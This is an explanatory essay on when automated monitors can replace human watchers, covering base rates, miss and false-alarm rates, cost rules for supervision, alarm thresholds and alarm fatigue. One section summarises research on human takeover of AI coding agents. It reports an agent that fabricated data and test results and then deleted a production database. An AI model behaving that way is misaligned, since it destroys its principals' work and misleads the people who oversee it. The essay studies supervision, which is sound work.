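# When an automated monitor can replace a human watcher: accuracy, rare severe failures and the cost of supervision

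## What it means to leave a process to a monitor

An automated monitor is a system that watches a process for a dangerous condition and raises an alarm or intervenes when it finds one. Examples include smoke detectors, low-water cut-outs on steam boilers, obstacle detectors on driverless trains and programs that check the actions of AI coding agents. Engineers have used such devices to replace human watchers for decades. IMO's *Recommendation on Safety Measures for Periodically Unattended Machinery Spaces of Cargo Ships* (1971), from the United Nations shipping agency, set conditions for engine rooms without a watchkeeper. HSE's *Safe management of industrial steam and hot water boilers* (2011), from Britain's workplace safety regulator, reported a significant increase in unmanned boilers and attributed it mainly to more reliable electronic controls. Deciding whether a monitor can replace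 a person is hardest where failures are rare and severe, because a bad monitor can look fine for years.

Suppose a factory heats a material in 1,000 overnight runs a year, and one run in 2,000 develops a fault that starts a fire unless the heating stops within ten minutes. Caltech's *Guidance for Unattended Experiments* lists fire first among the common hazards of unattended laboratory work, and attributes the risk to the lack of anyone there to step in.

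The *event* is the dangerous condition that someone or something has to catch in time. Here it is the fault; the fire is what follows a missed event. The *base rate*, written p, is the probability that a run contains an event: 1 in 2,000, or 0.05%. The *miss rate*, m, is the share of events that the monitor fails to catch in time, and the *false-alarm rate*, f, is the share of event-free runs on which it raises an alarm anyway. Let the factory's monitor have a miss rate of 1% and a false-alarm rate of 2%. (Medical researchers usually quote the complements: a sensitivity of 99% and a specificity of 98%.) Two years of operation then look like this on average:

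| | Alarm in time | No alarm, or too late | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with a fault | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Runs without a fault | 39.98 | 1,959.02 | 1,999 |
| All runs | 40.97 | 1,959.03 | 2,000 |

The fractions are long-run averages. Over 200,000 runs the monitor would catch 99 faults, miss one and raise 3,998 false alarms.

The *predictive value* of an alarm is the share of alarms that are real, or p(1 − m) divided by p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f. For this monitor it is 0.99 out of 40.97, or 2.4%, which is about one real alarm for every 40 false ones. The value is low because the factory has 1,999 harmless runs for every dangerous one, so even a small f makes the false-alarm term, (1 − p)f, much larger than the real-alarm term.

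The alarm is still useful. The chance of a fault on a given night is 0.05% before it sounds and about 48 times higher, or about 2.4%, afterwards. Whoever hears it should go and look, though they will probably find nothing.

People tend to get this wrong when they don't do the arithmetic. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, gives the standard medical example. If a test is right for 99% of the sick and 99% of the healthy, and one person in 10,000 has the disease, a patient who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill. He applied the same reasoning to software that watches computer logs for break-ins. He assumed a small installation that writes a million log records a day, with two attacks a day that touch ten records each, so 2 records in 100,000 belong to an attack. Even a detector that caught every attack record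 would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. If it caught only 70% of them, that share would drop only to 58%. If it caught them all but had a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, the share would fall to about 2%. His frequencies were assumptions, as he acknowledged, but the result depends very little on their exact values so long as attacks are rare. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, reached the same conclusion about cars. Collisions are so infrequent that even a sensitive warning system with few false alarms will give mostly false warnings.

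A false-alarm rate depends heavily on the unit it is counted in. Axelsson counted per log record, while the factory counts per run. If the factory's monitor takes 500 readings in each nightly run and its errors are independent, a 2% false-alarm rate per run means only about one false alarm in 25,000 readings.

### Why overall accuracy misleads

Overall accuracy is the share of all runs on which the monitor's verdict is right. The factory's monitor is right on 0.99 + 1,959.02 runs out of 2,000, or 98.0%. A box that contains no sensor and never alarms would be wrong only on the one run with a fault, so its accuracy would be 99.95%. But the factory would have a fire every two years on average with the box, compared with about one every 200 years with the monitor, provided that a timely alarm always leads to a stop.

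Accuracy is 1 − pm − (1 − p)f, where p is the probability of a fault, m is the miss rate and f is the false-alarm rate. Because p is tiny, the miss rate barely affects accuracy. If the monitor deteriorated until it missed half of all faults, its accuracy would fall only from 98.00% to 97.98%, but fires would go from one in 200 years to one in four years. For a rare event, accuracy is therefore very nearly 1 − f and hardly reflects how well the monitor catches faults, which is its purpose.

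The accuracy of a monitor's silence can mislead in a similar way. When the monitor stays quiet, the run is safe in more than 99.999% of cases, but the figure for the empty box, which never raises an alarm, is already 99.95%. Axelsson found the same in his log records, where nearly all silences were correct whatever share of the attacks the detector caught.

Anyone choosing a monitor needs to know m and f separately, along with p and roughly how serious each kind of error is. In *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000) use these inputs in a rule for choosing between a person and a machine. The rule also includes the person's miss and false-alarm probabilities, because a human watcher can make both kinds of error too.

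### Four arrangements

"Replacing the watcher" is ambiguous because a watcher does several jobs. Sheridan, in *Automation*, divides the supervision of a machine into planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing problems, intervening and learning from experience. A device might take over the monitoring and leave the diagnosis and the intervention to a person, or it might intervene as well. For the factory that gives four ways to run the night:

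| Arrangement | Who looks for the fault | Who stops the heating | If the monitor misses the fault | Unattended? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person watches alone | The watcher | The watcher | There is no monitor | No |
| A person watches alongside a monitor | Both | Either | The watcher may still notice | No |
| A monitor calls a person | The monitor | The person who answers | Fire | Yes |
| A monitor acts, with nobody on call | The monitor | The monitor | Fire | Yes |

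A process is attended if somebody looks for faults without waiting for the monitor to report them; otherwise it is unattended. A technician asleep at home beside her phone can respond when the monitor alarms, by finding out what is wrong or by restarting the run after a false alarm. She can't help with a fault that the monitor missed, because her phone doesn't ring. This is easy to overlook when a manager describes the process as having "a person in the loop".

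Carmakers make the same main distinction. SAE International's *Automated Driving*, an early summary of its six levels of driving automation, separates the levels at which the human driver monitors the road from those at which the system does. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation* further distinguishes Level 3 from Level 4. At Level 3 the car alerts the driver in time to resume driving, for instance when a snowstorm begins, while at Level 4 it can bring itself to a safe state, called a "minimal risk condition", without the driver.

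Safety rules can class an experiment or a room as "unattended" even when people are nearby. The University of Bath's *Unattended Experiments Standard* (Robarts, 2024) applies the term to any experiment that runs for more than two hours with no knowledgeable person in the laboratory, even if other people are working at the next bench. Under the IMO text, an engine room counts as unattended even when an engineer supervises it from a control room next door, unless he can effectively see into the space and someone physically inspects the machinery at reasonable intervals. The reasoning is that an engineer behind a panel of instruments can no longer see, smell, touch or hear the onset of trouble himself and must rely on the instruments.

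An "unattended" process usually still has someone on call. The IMO measures assume that qualified people are available to answer alarms. The National University of Singapore, in *Unattended Experiments*, requires a telephone number where the responsible person can always be reached. The highest grade of railway automation, "unattended train operation", needs no staff on board, but the Office of Rail and Road's *Goal-setting Principles for Railway Health and Safety* (2024) still allows control-centre staff, the technical system, or both to handle emergencies.

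Steam boilers come closest to the overnight heating process, and the British trade guidance, CEA's *BG01* (2024), sets out five levels of supervision for them:

- A competent operator stays within sight and earshot of the boiler's alarms.
- The operator is on site, perhaps with other duties, and can reach the boiler house within five minutes.
- The operator visits at least daily, while a trained person on site answers alarms.
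- The operator visits at least daily, while a remote centre watches for alarms.
- The operator visits at least every 72 hours, while the boiler checks its own operation and its water chemistry, and an outside centre monitors it continuously.

From the second level on, the boiler must shut itself down safely when something goes wrong, so these levels combine a monitor that acts with a monitor that calls. All of them still need people, and CEA describes the last level as extremely rare because risk assessments reveal unforeseen risks and the equipment is expensive. A monitor that acts with nobody on call is more familiar as a single component, such as the over-temperature cut-off that Oklahoma State University's *Laboratory Unattended Experiments* prescribes for heated oil baths.

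The factory could also switch between arrangements during a single night. CEA requires an operator to be present whenever a boiler warms up from cold, however automated it is. Robarts asks experimenters to observe their equipment for at least an hour, under the exact conditions of the run, before leaving it. Similarly, a technician at the factory could stay during the heating-up and leave only the monitor for the steady hours afterward. Whether that would help depends on when the faults occur.

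### Detection in time

A correct alarm still counts as a miss if it comes after the factory's ten minutes are up. *Lessons Lost*, a MITRE review of research on failure detection, recounts a 1976 analysis by Curry and Gai that divides the response to a failure into three steps: detecting that something is wrong, identifying what it is, and correcting it. All three have to fit into the ten minutes. If the monitor alarms three minutes after the fault begins and the technician needs five to reach the heater, she has two minutes left to identify the problem and cut the power. If she lives twenty minutes away, the same alarm comes too late for her to prevent the fire.

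The arrangement therefore affects how good a detector has to be. A monitor that cuts the power itself can be slower than one that calls somebody. CEA requires a remote shut-down facility where no competent operator can reach the boiler within a reasonable time. The University of Minnesota's *Unattended Operations* (2016) sets a stricter rule for laboratory work, that a procedure should never run unattended if only a person can control its serious consequences. The heating process meets this rule because a temperature sensor can switch off a heating element, which is the university's own example of a fail-safe.

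For trains, the time limit can be expressed as a distance. The Office of Rail and Road asks that obstacle detection reach further ahead as a train's speed increases, so that braking can begin early enough. Jones's thesis on collision warnings, *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids*, describes a trade-off in warning earlier. An earlier alert gives the driver more time to respond, but it is more likely to be unnecessary, because the sensor was mistaken or the hazard would have cleared by itself.

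The factory's 1% miss rate already counts late catches as misses, but a supplier's figure may not, particularly if the detector was tested on recorded data with no time limit.

### Accuracy, availability and trust

Accuracy in the broad sense, meaning how often the monitor's judgement is right and in which direction it errs, describes a monitor that is working. Availability is the share of the time that the monitor is working. Suppose the factory's monitor catches 99% of faults when it is working, but is out of action on 1% of nights without anyone noticing, and faults are equally likely on those nights. It then catches 99% of the faults on 99% of the nights, or 98.01% overall. The effective miss rate almost doubles, from 1% to 1.99%, and no test of the working detector would reveal the change.

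A failure does much less harm if it triggers an alert, because the factory can then stop the run or send for a watcher. The IMO recommendation therefore calls for an alarm when the alarm system has an electrical failure, and for enough crew aboard to return to manned operation if an essential piece of equipment fails. CEA applies the same principle to the link between the boiler and the people monitoring it remotely. At the fourth of its levels, losing the link must sound an alarm, and at the fifth it must also shut down the boiler. CEA does not consider a device that only dials a telephone number when something goes wrong robust enough, unless it can check its own line, act when the line fails, or let someone remotely check the boiler and shut it down.

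Trust is an attitude held by the people around the monitor. Sheridan lists reliability as one ingredient of trust, along with robustness, familiarity, understandability, a clear account of what the machine intends, usefulness and the user's dependence on it. Most of these can change without changing the miss rate. They still matter to safety wherever a person has to act, because a technician may ignore a fire alarm she doesn't trust. Her own experience is also a poor guide to how much to trust the monitor. In an average year at the factory she answers about 20 false alarms, and she gets a real one about once every two years. She quickly learns the false-alarm rate, but she could work there for her whole career without learning anything about the miss rate.

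## Whether a watcher is worth the cost

Engineers call dividing work between people and machines *function allocation*. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, describes three traditional ways to do it. A designer can give each job to whichever does it better, automate everything that technology allows and leave people the rest, or automate a job only when that is cheaper than hiring somebody. The best-known guide to who does what better is a list Fitts compiled in 1951. He judged people better at detecting faint sights and sounds and at improvising, and machines better at responding quickly and repeating routine tasks. Critics found the list too general, and Sheridan objected that designers need data from the particular setting, and that such data mostly don't exist.

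In *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, Sheridan and Parasuraman proposed a rule that replaces the list with a calculation for one job, detecting failures. The rule compares expected values, the average results over many repetitions.

The inequality follows from the two sets of error rates, the base rate and the costs. Let m₁ and f₁ be the person's miss and false-alarm rates, and m₂ and f₂ the machine's. Let L be how much worse it is to miss an event than to catch it, and F how much worse it is to raise a false alarm than to stay quiet on a harmless run. (Each of these combines the cost of the wrong decision with the forgone benefit of the right one.) A detector's errors then cost pmL + (1 − p)fF per run on average, and the machine is the better choice if

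p(m₁ − m₂)L > (1 − p)(f₂ − f₁)F.

The left side is the saving from missing fewer events, and the right side is the cost of the machine's extra false alarms. Suppose a fire at the factory costs $2 million, and a person watching the heater alone would miss 20% of faults and never raise a false alarm. The factory's monitor misses 1%, so it saves 0.0005 × 0.19 × $2 million, or $190 a run. Its false alarms, on 2% of harmless runs, would outweigh that saving only if each one cost more than about $9,500.

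In some cases, choosing between detectors takes less information. A detector with fewer misses and fewer false alarms is better whatever each error costs. If the false-alarm rates are equal, only the misses matter. If events become rarer while the costs stay the same, the left side shrinks towards zero and the right side hardly changes, so the detector with fewer false alarms eventually becomes the better choice, however many events it misses. Even the box with no sensor would be better than the factory's monitor if each false alarm cost more than about $50,000.

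Sheridan and Parasuraman also discuss criteria other than expected value. A common alternative in signal detection generally is to limit one kind of error and then minimise the other. A regulator might insist that a detector miss no more than 5% of faults, which would rule out the lone person however low the wage. Expected value also treats a small chance of a ruinous loss as equivalent to a modest regular bill, and a firm that couldn't survive the loss may not accept that equivalence.

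### Keeping a watcher beside the monitor

The criterion is for choosing between two detectors. A manager who already has the monitor must instead decide whether to keep paying someone to supervise it. The rule for that decision can be derived in one line of algebra, though it does not come from Sheridan and Parasuraman.

As before, p is the base rate and m the monitor's miss rate. Let d be the share of the monitor's misses that the watcher would catch, and w the cost of having her there for one run. She prevents a loss of L in a share p × m × d of runs, so watching pays only if

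p × m × d × L > w.

The break-even miss rate is therefore w / (p × d × L). The watcher is worth her cost only if the monitor's miss rate is higher than this. This formula leaves out false alarms.

Suppose the watcher costs $150 a run and catches 80% of what the monitor misses. If a failure would cost $2 million, the break-even miss rate is 150 / (0.0005 × 0.8 × 2,000,000), or 18.75%. The factory's monitor misses only 1%, so the watcher prevents just $8 of expected loss per run and isn't worth her cost. If a failure would cost $200 million, perhaps because the heater stands next to a chemical store, the break-even rate falls to 0.19%. The watcher then prevents $800 of expected loss per run and is worth the $150.

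The same rule gives a break-even loss, w / (p × m × d). At a 1% miss rate it is $37.5 million, which is also what the factory would spend on watching for each fire prevented. If the monitor is down without anyone noticing on 1% of nights, its effective miss rate is 1.99% and the break-even loss falls to about $19 million. Since the factors multiply, misjudging the miss rate by a factor of two is as large an error as misjudging the loss by a factor of two.

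The value of d is easy to get wrong. Using 0.8 means assuming that the person's catch rate when she works alone also holds for the faults the monitor missed. But a fault that is hard for the monitor to detect may also be hard for her. *Systems with Human Monitors* models the person and the device as observers of partly correlated noisy channels, and shows that the alarm setting best for the device alone is not the best for the pair. She may also be less alert than when she works alone. People can be slower or less accurate at taking over from failed automation than at doing the task unaided, according to *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* describes an "automation conundrum", in which a supervisor becomes less likely to notice and step in as the automation becomes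 more reliable.

Suppose d is only 0.05. With the $200 million loss, the break-even miss rate rises from 0.19% to 3%, so the factory's monitor, which misses 1% of faults, no longer justifies paying a watcher. With the $2 million loss, the formula gives a break-even rate of 300%, which is impossible, so a watcher is never worth the cost. Even if the monitor missed every fault, she would save an average of $50 a run and cost $150.

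The next table adds the watching cost to the expected cost of fires, per run, for the factory's 1% monitor.

| Arrangement | Fire costs $2 million | Fire costs $200 million |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone, missing 20% | $350 | $20,150 |
| Monitor alone | $10 | $1,000 |
| Monitor and watcher, d = 0.8 | $152 | $350 |
| Monitor and watcher, d = 0.05 | $159.50 | $1,100 |

The monitor easily beats the lone person here, and even a much worse monitor would. A person alone costs w + 0.2pL and a monitor alone costs pmL, so the monitor is cheaper whenever m is below 0.2 + w/(pL). With the $2 million loss, it could miss up to 35% of faults. The extra 15 percentage points come from dividing the $150 saved in wages by $1,000, the cost of a fire multiplied by the chance of a fault. With the $200 million loss, the same $150 adds only 0.15 of a point, so the limit is 20.15%. As the possible loss grows, the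 saved wages matter less, and the monitor has to be nearly as accurate as the person.

A monitor can cost less than a person, and using both can cost less than either. If a fire costs $2 million, a monitor that misses 25% of faults costs $250 a run on its own, compared with $350 for a person alone. Adding a watcher with d = 0.8 would bring the monitor's total down to $200. With that watcher, the factory should keep both for any miss rate between 18.75% and 35%, even though the monitor alone is better than the person alone. With the $200 million loss, that range runs from 0.19% to 20.15%, which would cover most monitors that anyone would seriously consider buying. A monitor outperforming a person is therefore weak evidence for removing the person, unless d is known to be small.

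### What watching costs

Wages are the easiest part of w to measure. The factory does 1,000 runs a year, or nearly three a night, so $150 a run is about $410 a night. If the same watcher looked after twice as many heaters, the wage per run would halve, but she would probably notice less at each one.

Unattended operation also costs money, so w is strictly the cost of attended operation minus the cost of unattended operation. The factory's false alarms wake the on-call technician about 20 times a year. If each resulting visit costs $500, and a watcher already on site would handle the same alarms at no extra cost, unattended operation costs $10 a run, and w should be $140.

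Watching overnight adds to w even when nobody is paid for it. A researcher who sits up with her own experiment adds nothing to the laboratory's payroll, but she loses a night's sleep and probably much of the next day's work. Tiredness also lowers d, because it reduces what she contributes. Inagaki notes that people may lose their advantage over a machine after long hours, even at tasks that people do better.

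The ten-minute limit makes it difficult to save money by combining the watch with other work. If the watcher needs one minute to look at the heater and cut the power, she has to check it at least every nine minutes, or about 53 times in an eight-hour run. Checking every half-hour would catch at most 30% of the faults that the monitor missed, even if she recognised every fault she saw, because most would turn into fires between visits.

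If every check costs the same, halving the number of checks halves both the cost and the number of faults caught, provided that faults are equally likely at any time and the checks are at least nine minutes apart. Occasional checking is then no better value than constant checking. It is better value only if the first few interruptions cost less than later ones. One check an hour may hardly disturb someone's work, while a check every nine minutes makes concentrated work impossible.

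Profit lost on cancelled runs is easy to overlook because it doesn't appear on an invoice. Suppose the factory requires a watcher for every run but can find one for only 900 of its 1,000 runs a year, and each run makes a profit of $1,500 before the costs of watching and fires. The factory loses $150,000 a year on the 100 cancelled runs. Spreading that loss over the other 900 adds about $167 to w, more than doubling it. With the $2 million loss, the break-even miss rate rises from 18.75% to about 40%.

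A cancelled run can't start a fire, so the calculation should subtract the expected fire losses that cancelling avoids. If a fire costs $2 million, this barely matters, because the expected loss from an unattended run is only $10. If a fire costs $200 million, the expected loss is $1,000, which is more than the $500 forgone by cancelling the run.

### When different people pay for the watcher and for the fire

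The break-even rule adds up costs as though one person paid them all. The factory usually pays the watcher, but a fire also harms its insurer, neighbours and staff. Suppose a fire would cause $200 million of damage, of which the factory would bear $2 million. The watcher costs $150 per run and prevents $800 of expected damage, but the factory's share of that $800 is $8. The factory therefore saves money by doing without her, while its neighbours bear the extra risk.

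A firm's limited resources can have the same effect, even when the law makes it liable for everything. If the factory is worth $20 million and would go bankrupt in a larger fire, its owners can't lose more than $20 million, so watching is worth at most $80 a run to them. Insurance spreads the loss but may weaken the incentive further. A factory that pays only the first $100,000 of a claim gains 40 cents a run from the watcher, unless the insurer lowers the premium for attended runs or makes attendance a condition of cover. Rules that require attendance can therefore be reasonable even when every operator correctly calculates that a watcher isn't worth the cost to them, because that calculation may omit most of the loss.

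Whoever makes the decision can also have an incentive to require too much watching. A laboratory director who has students stay up all night, without paying for it or taking a turn, saves $8 of expected loss at what seems to be no cost, while the students bear the $150. An outsider making the decision would want to ask the students what the night costs them, since the director has little reason to find out.

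The watcher may also be injured by a failure she doesn't prevent, such as a fire that would have destroyed only property if the building had been empty. If d is 0.8, she is present for the fifth of the monitor's missed faults that she fails to stop, and if d is 0.05, that share rises to 95%. The formula uses the same loss, L, with and without a watcher, so it overstates the value of keeping her in a dangerous process. An employer may be able to reduce this risk by putting her behind a wall with a remote cut-off, though she would then have to rely more on instruments.

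### Watching only when the risk is high

So far this section has treated the choice as all or nothing. Inagaki argues that designers should decide "who does what and when", and gives aircraft as an example. Pilots usually control both steering and climb at takeoff, often hand both to the automation during the cruise, and may take one back for the descent. Sheridan calls this *trading* control and distinguishes it from *sharing* control, where the person and the computer work on the same function at the same time.

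The timing of faults could be the most important factor in whether the factory's watcher is worth the cost. Suppose runs last eight hours, 90% of faults occur in the first hour, and a fire costs $200 million. At d = 0.8, watching for the whole run is worth $800 and costs $150. The first hour provides $720 of that benefit for $18.75, while the remaining seven hours provide $80 for $131.25, so the factory should send the watcher home after the first hour. The rule is best applied to each period separately, because the benefit can exceed the cost over the whole run even when some hours aren't worth watching.

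A recent event can also change the risk. With the $2 million loss, the watcher pays for herself once the chance of a fault in a run exceeds 0.94%, about 19 times the factory's usual rate. If a fault on Monday meant a 1 in 50 chance of another on Tuesday, perhaps because the repair might have failed, watching on Tuesday would be worth $320. The factory could do without a watcher for most of the year and call one in after a fault.

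In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) study this kind of policy for AI agents that work on long projects, such as writing software. They are concerned that an agent's mistakes can lead to more mistakes. In one recorded coding session, an agent tried to read a script from the wrong location, although an earlier search had found the right one. Yan and colleagues call this an *action* error. The agent later reported that a piece of setup was missing, although it had inspected code that contained it. They call this a *state* error, meaning that the agent misunderstood the state of the project. They also cite a coding agent from the company Replit that fabricated data and test results before it deleted a production database in July 2025.

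They model these errors as a Hawkes process, in which each error raises the rate of further errors above a baseline and the increase fades with time. Either kind of error can make both kinds more likely. Catching an error is worth more when errors cluster, because it also prevents the errors that would have followed from it. In the simplest version, where each error directly triggers n others on average and n is below 1, one original error leads to an average of 1/(1 − n) errors in total, including itself. If n is one half, the total is two.

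Some evidence suggests that real errors cluster. Yan and colleagues fitted models with and without error history to two archives of agent behaviour, then compared how much probability each model gave to the actual outcomes in held-out data. History improved the predictions in both archives. In the larger one, which had 9,017 decisions and 270 failures, the gain was 4.2 natural-log units per 1,000 decisions, so the model with history gave about 0.4% more probability to the outcome of an average decision. The other archive had only 52 errors in its test sessions, and the error labels were provisional. Neither comparison tests the delegation model's assumption that human checking stops errors from spreading.

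In that model, a supervisor switches between two modes. In human mode, a person directs the work with AI assistance and decides how much effort to put into checking. In autonomous mode, a fixed AI policy runs the project with a small automatic safeguard. The supervisor sees the project's quality and the history of errors, and chooses how urgently to take control or hand it back. The score rises with the project's quality and falls with operating costs, checking costs, instability and each handover. The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, to find a good policy in simulation.

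The learned policy scored −93.6 when the AI began in control, against −98.1 for leaving the AI in control throughout (higher is better). When a person began in control, it scored −94.7, against −96.0 for keeping the person there. How much it used the person depended heavily on how strongly errors triggered one another and on how much human time cost. These are the results for projects that began under AI control, where a burst means at least three errors within one unit of time:

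| Simulated setting | Time under human control | Errors per project | Projects with a burst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 46.4% | 5.40 | 45.9% |
| Triggering at half strength | 0.9% | 5.59 | 45.9% |
| Triggering at 1.5 times strength | 73.6% | 5.13 | 38.6% |
| Fixed cost of human control 25% lower | 76.0% | 5.05 | 36.7% |
| Fixed cost of human control 25% higher | 13.7% | 6.20 | 57.4% |

Projects with the strongest triggering had fewer errors than those with the weakest, because the policy gave the person control for much longer. An error count from a supervised system may therefore be a poor guide to how the system would behave unsupervised. As the break-even rule would suggest, when human time cost more, the policy used less supervision and more errors remained. The person checked harder while in control, but she checked less overall because she was in control for much less time.

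When Yan and colleagues doubled the handover fee, human control fell from 46.4% to 43.0% of the time in projects that began with the AI, and rose from 58.4% to 82.5% in those that began with a person. Expensive handovers tend to keep the starting arrangement in place, so that arrangement deserves more thought than it would if switching were free.

Catching errors accounts for only part of the simulated benefit of human control. In the model, checking reduces the errors that earlier errors trigger but doesn't change the baseline rate. That baseline alone produces 4.8 errors in an average project, so even perfect checking could remove only about 0.6 of the 5.4 in the first row of the table. The person also improves results by choosing the work herself instead of relying on an AI whose recommendations get worse after its own errors, so a watcher who only looks for faults would contribute less.

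Another assumption of the model is that the supervisor sees every error as soon as it happens. This leaves out the main difficulty at the factory, where the worst faults are the ones the monitor has missed. Yan and colleagues point out that delays in detection would let errors accumulate before anyone took over, and could make sustained supervision more valuable. Calling a person in after trouble works only if someone or something notices the trouble. It does not protect against a severe first event, and the factory's typical fire would be one, since faults there are two years apart on average.

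The simulated supervisor also can't take control at a chosen moment. She chooses a switching rate, and the switch follows after a random delay. At the highest rate the simulation allows, the delay averages a quarter of a time unit, in projects that last eight units. If each unit were an hour of a night at the factory, she would wait 15 minutes on average and have less than an even chance of taking over within the ten minutes before a fire. Yan and colleagues therefore present the model as a way to allocate supervision over a long project, and leave critical incidents to an immediate override that the model doesn't include.

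## Where to set the alarm when events are rare

A monitor's miss rate depends partly on the alarm threshold someone chooses. The factory's monitor turns its sensor readings into a score and alarms when that score reaches the threshold. Swets (1992) points out in *The Science of Choosing the Right Decision Threshold in High-Stakes Diagnostics* that many diagnostic tasks need such a threshold, because the evidence is a matter of degree and the decision is yes or no. A lower threshold catches more faults but produces more false alarms.

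Signal detection theory describes this trade-off with two overlapping distributions of scores, one from harmless runs and one from runs with a fault. The gap between them depends on the sensors and the software. Once those are fixed, moving the threshold reduces either misses or false alarms only by increasing the other, as plotted on the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. To reduce both kinds of error at once, the factory needs a better monitor.

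### The cheapest threshold

Let q be the probability of a fault given tonight's readings, L the loss that an alarm would prevent, and c the cost of a false alarm (F in Sheridan and Parasuraman's rule). Silence has an expected cost of qL. An alarm avoids that loss but wastes c if there is no fault, so its expected cost is (1 − q)c. The alarm is cheaper when (1 − q)c is less than qL, which rearranges to

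q > c / (c + L).

This is a case of the general principle in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) that a classifier should choose the answer with the lowest expected cost, given the probabilities.

Suppose the monitor cuts the power itself, and an unnecessary stop costs $300 in delay. If a fire would cost $2 million, the alarm threshold is 300 / 2,000,300, or about 0.015%. The base rate is 0.05%, so the probability of a fault is more than three times the threshold before the monitor takes any readings. The monitor should therefore stay silent only if its readings are at least 3.3 times as likely on a harmless night as on a night with a fault. A monitor that has lost its sensor has no readings that could meet this condition, so it should alarm.

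This need not mean stopping every run, because a good monitor produces very strong evidence of safety on most nights. The table shows what different settings would cost if both distributions were bell-shaped and equally wide, with the gap between them chosen to match the monitor's current error rates.

| False-alarm rate | Miss rate | False alarms a year | Years between fires | Expected cost per run |
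|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 1 | 20 | $99 |
| 0.5% | 3.6% | 5 | 56 | $37 |
| 2% (current) | 1% | 20 | 200 | $16 |
| 2.8% (cheapest) | 0.7% | 28 | 290 | $15 |
| 10% | 0.1% | 100 | 2,100 | $31 |

The cheapest setting stops fewer than 3% of harmless runs. The factory doesn't need to find it exactly, because costs change little near it, but setting the threshold much too high is worse than setting it somewhat too low. With a poor monitor, whose two distributions were only one standard deviation apart, the same rule would stop 76% of harmless runs, so the factory would benefit more from a better sensor than from a better threshold.

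A manager should adjust the threshold before working out what a watcher would add, because the threshold affects whether a watcher is worth paying for. With a $200 million fire, the monitor's current setting leaves $1,000 of expected fire loss per run, so a watcher who caught 80% of the misses would easily be worth her $150. But the current setting is far from the cheapest one for a loss that large. If the factory lowered the threshold until the monitor stopped 19% of harmless runs, the miss rate would fall to about 0.02%. Fires and false alarms together would then cost about $80 a run, and the watcher could prevent at most $22 of loss.

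That calculation relies heavily on the bell-shaped curves, which may be badly wrong at the extremes. A fault in a cable that no sensor covers produces the same score as a harmless night, so the monitor will miss it at any useful threshold. If even 0.5% of faults are of this kind, an expected loss of $500 per run remains wherever the threshold is set, and a watcher who could catch most of them would be worth her wage again.

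The rule also assumes that an alarm prevents the whole loss. If stopping the heater prevented only one fire in ten, the effective L would be $200,000 and the threshold would be 0.15%, three times the base rate. The monitor should then stay silent unless there is positive evidence of a fault. For the factory, silence becomes the better default when stopping the heater prevents fewer than about 30% of fires.

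### When people stop answering

The main practical objection to a low threshold is that people may stop responding after repeated false alarms, whereas an automatic cut-off responds to the hundredth as it did to the first. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, apply the cost calculation to Aesop's fable. If each call costs six villagers an hour's work worth $10 each, and a wolf would take three sheep worth $200 each, the boy should call whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%. Up to 90% of his calls could then be false. The villagers stopped responding after two or three false calls, which was irrational on these figures, and they lost the sheep.

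Researchers have studied this problem most closely in hospitals. For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every monitor alarm in five adult intensive care units for 31 days. They counted more than 2.5 million, of which 381,560 were audible, or 187 per bed per day. Specialists examined 12,671 alarms that signalled abnormal heart rhythms and judged 88.8% of them false. Drew and colleagues also describe a death reported in the press in 2010. The patient's monitor had given several low-heart-rate alarms before a cardiac arrest, and nobody working on the unit remembered hearing them. Government investigators concluded that alarm fatigue, in which frequent alarms desensitise staff, had contributed to the death.

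*The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses*, a review, cites a survey in which 93% of nurses said alarm fatigue led to alarms being silenced or ignored. But self-reports can't show how much more slowly nurses respond, or whether they ignore the alarms that matter.

Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, filmed 210 hours of care given by 36 nurses to 40 patients at a children's hospital. Of the alarms about a patient's condition, 87% in intensive care and 99% on an ordinary ward were "nonactionable", meaning they called for no treatment or consultation. The researchers also timed responses to potentially critical alarms that sounded when no clinician was in the room.

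In intensive care, the median response time was 1.6 minutes if the same patient's monitor had produced fewer than 30 nonactionable alarms in the previous two hours, and 16 minutes if it had produced 80 or more. On the ward the median hardly changed, but the time nurses took to answer 90% of alarms rose from 25 minutes in the quietest group to 64 minutes in the noisiest. The noisiest intensive care group contained only 27 alarms, and the study was too small to adjust for workload. A patient whose monitor alarms constantly may also have a very busy nurse.

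A larger study at the same hospital did not find the effect. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reports that the study covered 100 children, 38 nurses and 11,745 alarms, of which only 50 were actionable. This time the researchers accounted for several influences at once, and the number of nonactionable alarms in the previous two hours made no difference to response time. Nurses took 1.2 minutes to answer alarms for lethal heart rhythms and 10.4 minutes for other alarms. Nurses with a single patient took 3.5 minutes, while those with more than two took 10.6. Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?* adds that the average response to actionable alarms was under one minute, and suggests that the nurses were good at predicting which alarms would be important.

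The second study is better evidence about the short-term effect, because it was larger and separated the effect of alarm exposure from that of workload. Neither study shows how years of false alarms affect nurses, since all these nurses worked where almost no alarms required action. Nurses with less than a year's experience responded in 4.4 minutes, while the others took 8.8. The newer nurses may not have learned to ignore alarms yet, or they may have been worse at judging which ones could wait.

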